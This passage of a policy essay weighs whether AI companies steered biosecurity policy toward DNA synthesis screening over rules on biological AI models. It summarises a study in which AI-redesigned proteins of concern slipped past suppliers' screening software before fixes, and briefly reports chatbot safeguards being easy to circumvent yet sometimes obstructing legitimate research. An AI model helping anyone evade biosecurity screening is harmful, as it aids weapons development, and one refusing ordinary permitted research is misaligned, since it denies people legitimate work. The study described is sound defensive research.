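Even without any lobbying, an official choosing between screening and restrictions on biological models would have found screening attractive. Screening applies only when someone tries to turn a design into DNA, and the Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not work. A rule on models affects everyone who uses them, including the many scientists who never build a design.

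Screening also works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from Evo 2, a foreign model or an old journal article. American restrictions on models would do nothing about a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ChinaTalk notes that open models are harder to govern.

Sellers of gene-length DNA are also easier to regulate than biological AI tools, because there are far fewer of them and each has premises, customers and a business to lose. A regulator can inspect a supplier every year and correct a mistake in a screening rule before the next order, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

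Synthesis screening was ready by 2023, but regulating biological models would have required officials to decide which ones were dangerous before anyone had agreed on how to test them.

ChinaTalk adds that chatbot safeguards are easy to get around and sometimes so blunt that they get in the way of legitimate work. It reports that Anthropic automatically sends some users to a weaker model, which made the article harder to research.

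The argument about downloadable models is the most convincing of these, but it applies best to models that are already public. It is a poor objection to testing a new model before release or restricting data that scientists have not yet produced, because the fact that rules are hard to enforce is a reason to act earlier there.

### Timing, opponents and people with no stake in AI

The timing is strong evidence that AI companies did not cause governments to choose screening. Epstein and colleagues show that suppliers were screening orders long before chatbots. HHS had also drafted its broader guidance before ChatGPT existed. The Institute for Progress, which later helped to organise the open letter, published its paper on screening in February 2023. Its introduction starts with DNA synthesis becoming cheaper and easier, not with AI.

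But this explains only where screening came from. AI companies could still have discouraged governments from adding restrictions on models after 2023. There is good evidence that the industry tried to do this for frontier models, and some evidence from New York that it succeeded.

No comparable campaign over biological models is on record. Their developers seem to have said little in public even about the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Baker and Church's editorial and the designers' pledge may have made officials less interested in new rules, but nobody has produced a memo, meeting note or changed draft to show it. Perhaps the developers didn't need to campaign because few politicians were trying to regulate them.

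People with little or no stake in AI also supported screening, from the US government's biosecurity advisory board in 2006 to the academics and NGOs who responded to the European Commission in 2025. Philanthropic money makes some recent specialists less independent than they appear, but it can't explain support that predates the grants.

Many of the specialists, however, wanted more than screening. Inglesby signed the open letter and also asked for governance of AI models. NTI campaigns for a screening law and works on managed access to biological tools and data. CSIS recommended both better screening and government tests of biological models in the same report. They did not propose screening as a substitute for rules on models, and officials adopted only part of what they wanted.

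Some specialists would spend additional money on measures other than screening. Gigi Gronvall told *Science*, as retold by 王, that screening is necessary but only one of many measures, and that vaccines, hospital preparedness and other pandemic defences deserve more resources. Those defences would also help against natural outbreaks, which screening and model restrictions cannot do.

One of the best signs that the policies are not rivals is that the same New York legislator, Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored bills on two related risks, the RAISE Act and a 2025 bill on synthesis screening listed by Hopkins. AI company leaders endorsed screening in 2026, whereas the industry had pressed for changes to RAISE. However, the screening bill mainly affects another industry, so AI companies would have had little reason to oppose it.

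### Can screening keep up with AI?

If AI designs can evade screening, relying on screening alone is harder to defend. The best known test is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. They used openly available AI software to redesign proteins of concern and found that suppliers' screening programs could not reliably recognise the new versions.

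Before publishing, the researchers worked with the programs' makers to fix them. The updated programs did much better, especially with the redesigned proteins most likely to have kept their function, but still missed some. The team did not make the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

The authors came from several of the groups whose influence is in dispute. Wittmann and Horvitz work at Microsoft, and their co-authors included James Diggans of Twist, Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid and Tessa Alexanian, then at IBBIS. Horvitz, Diggans and Flyangolts later signed the open letter. Finding a serious but repairable fault in screening suited them better than finding that it was hopeless. But they also published a weakness in products that some of them made or used. Few outsiders would have had both the design skills and the access to do the work.

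Both sides of the argument about a tilt can cite the study. It shows that biological AI models can weaken screening, which is a reason to do something about the models. It also shows that suppliers can update their screening software after a model is released.

Screening's reliance on lists is another weak point. CSIS counts only 63 regulated agents and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 items with export controls included. A supplier that checks only for these could miss a new threat that resembles none of them. CSIS thinks designing such a threat is considerably beyond today's AI, but wants screening software to judge what a sequence does as well as what it looks like. Gammack, whose company would have to run such software, agrees that compulsory screening has to come with better technology.

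Even Sentinel Bio, which has put much of its effort into screening, no longer presents current screening as enough. Monrad and colleagues wrote that new ways of assembling genomes from short strands make screening gene-length DNA "insufficient as a standalone safeguard". They added that AI agents may make many screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated. They want to extend screening to shorter strands, secure benchtop machines, and start work on other weak points, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens. These measures all apply to the physical world, so Sentinel is responding to the limits of screening mostly with more controls on biology rather than on AI.

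Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA, a problem that better software can't solve. Screening will miss someone who starts with a natural pathogen, but restrictions on AI would also do little to stop that person if they don't need AI.

### Rivals for money more than for purpose

Screening and restrictions on models or data can each stop attempts that the other misses. Suppose, for illustration, that screening stops 80% of attempts and the restrictions stop 50%. If the two fail independently, 20% × 50% = 10% of attempts get past both, half as many as with screening alone. The benefit shrinks if the same people can defeat both, since someone able to retrain a biological model may also know how to disguise an order. In the worst case, every attempt that gets past screening also gets past the restrictions, so 20% still get through and the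 restrictions add no protection.

The two approaches also depend on each other. Wittmann's team needed capable design software to find the fault in screening. A blanket restriction on such software could have kept that fault hidden from the people who could repair it. Controlled access would avoid this if it included people who test screening programs. A developer that tested its model before release could also warn suppliers about new kinds of design.

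Synthesis screening and the testing of biological models compete for staff and money. NTI notes that NIST's duties under NSTM-6 are "subject to the availability of funding", and CAISI, which would be the obvious body to test the models, is part of NIST. If budgets stay tight, officials may have to choose between them even if they think both are worthwhile.

Political attention is also limited. A politician who has voted for screening can claim to have acted on AI and biological weapons, and may feel less pressure to do anything harder. There is no known evidence that this has happened, and Congress has not passed a screening mandate. The possibility is still a good reason to watch what the AI companies do after any such law passes.

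### Is this regulatory capture?

Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things of anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must first say what policy would serve the public interest, in a form that others can challenge. They must then give evidence that policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry intended the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

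For biological AI models, a reasonable benchmark would be compulsory synthesis screening plus government tests of the few most capable models. Many specialists support something like this, and it would leave most researchers alone. American policy falls short of it, and moved further away when President Trump revoked the 10^23 reporting threshold. But the allegation fails on the last requirement, because nothing known connects the developers who benefited to the revocation. Many of them are universities and non-profits with little lobbying capacity, and Trump's general opposition to regulating AI is enough to explain his decision.

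New York's RAISE Act comes closer to meeting the standard. An earlier version would have banned unreasonably dangerous models, a later one imposed lighter duties, and one account attributes the change to industry pressure. There is no proof, however, that the original would have served the public better. According to MultiState, it relied on developers to determine whether their own models were too dangerous, so a careless or dishonest company might have found it easy to satisfy. The case is good evidence of industry influence and could plausibly be called capture. But the law was about frontier models, and weakening it did not lead anyone to choose synthesis screening.

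The screening policy would be an unusual case of regulatory capture, because the industry it regulates has asked for compulsory rules. Large DNA suppliers could still shape the details to hurt small ones, as Hopkins rightly warns. AI companies could also favour screening because someone else pays for it. Neither motive shows that the policy is against the public interest, since screening would be worth having even if AI developers had strict duties too.

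The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that AI companies or protein designers captured policy and diverted it to screening. Unequal influence probably helped frontier companies avoid stricter state laws, but neglect explains the lack of stricter rules for biological models better than lobbying does. Suppliers, software makers, specialists, funders and eventually AI executives backed screening. A few good papers supported data controls, but nobody was building the system those controls would need.

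Private records could change this conclusion. An email in which a company offered to support screening if officials dropped tests of biological models would be strong evidence of a trade. So would drafts of NSTM-6 or the AI Action Plan showing that officials removed such tests after a developer objected.
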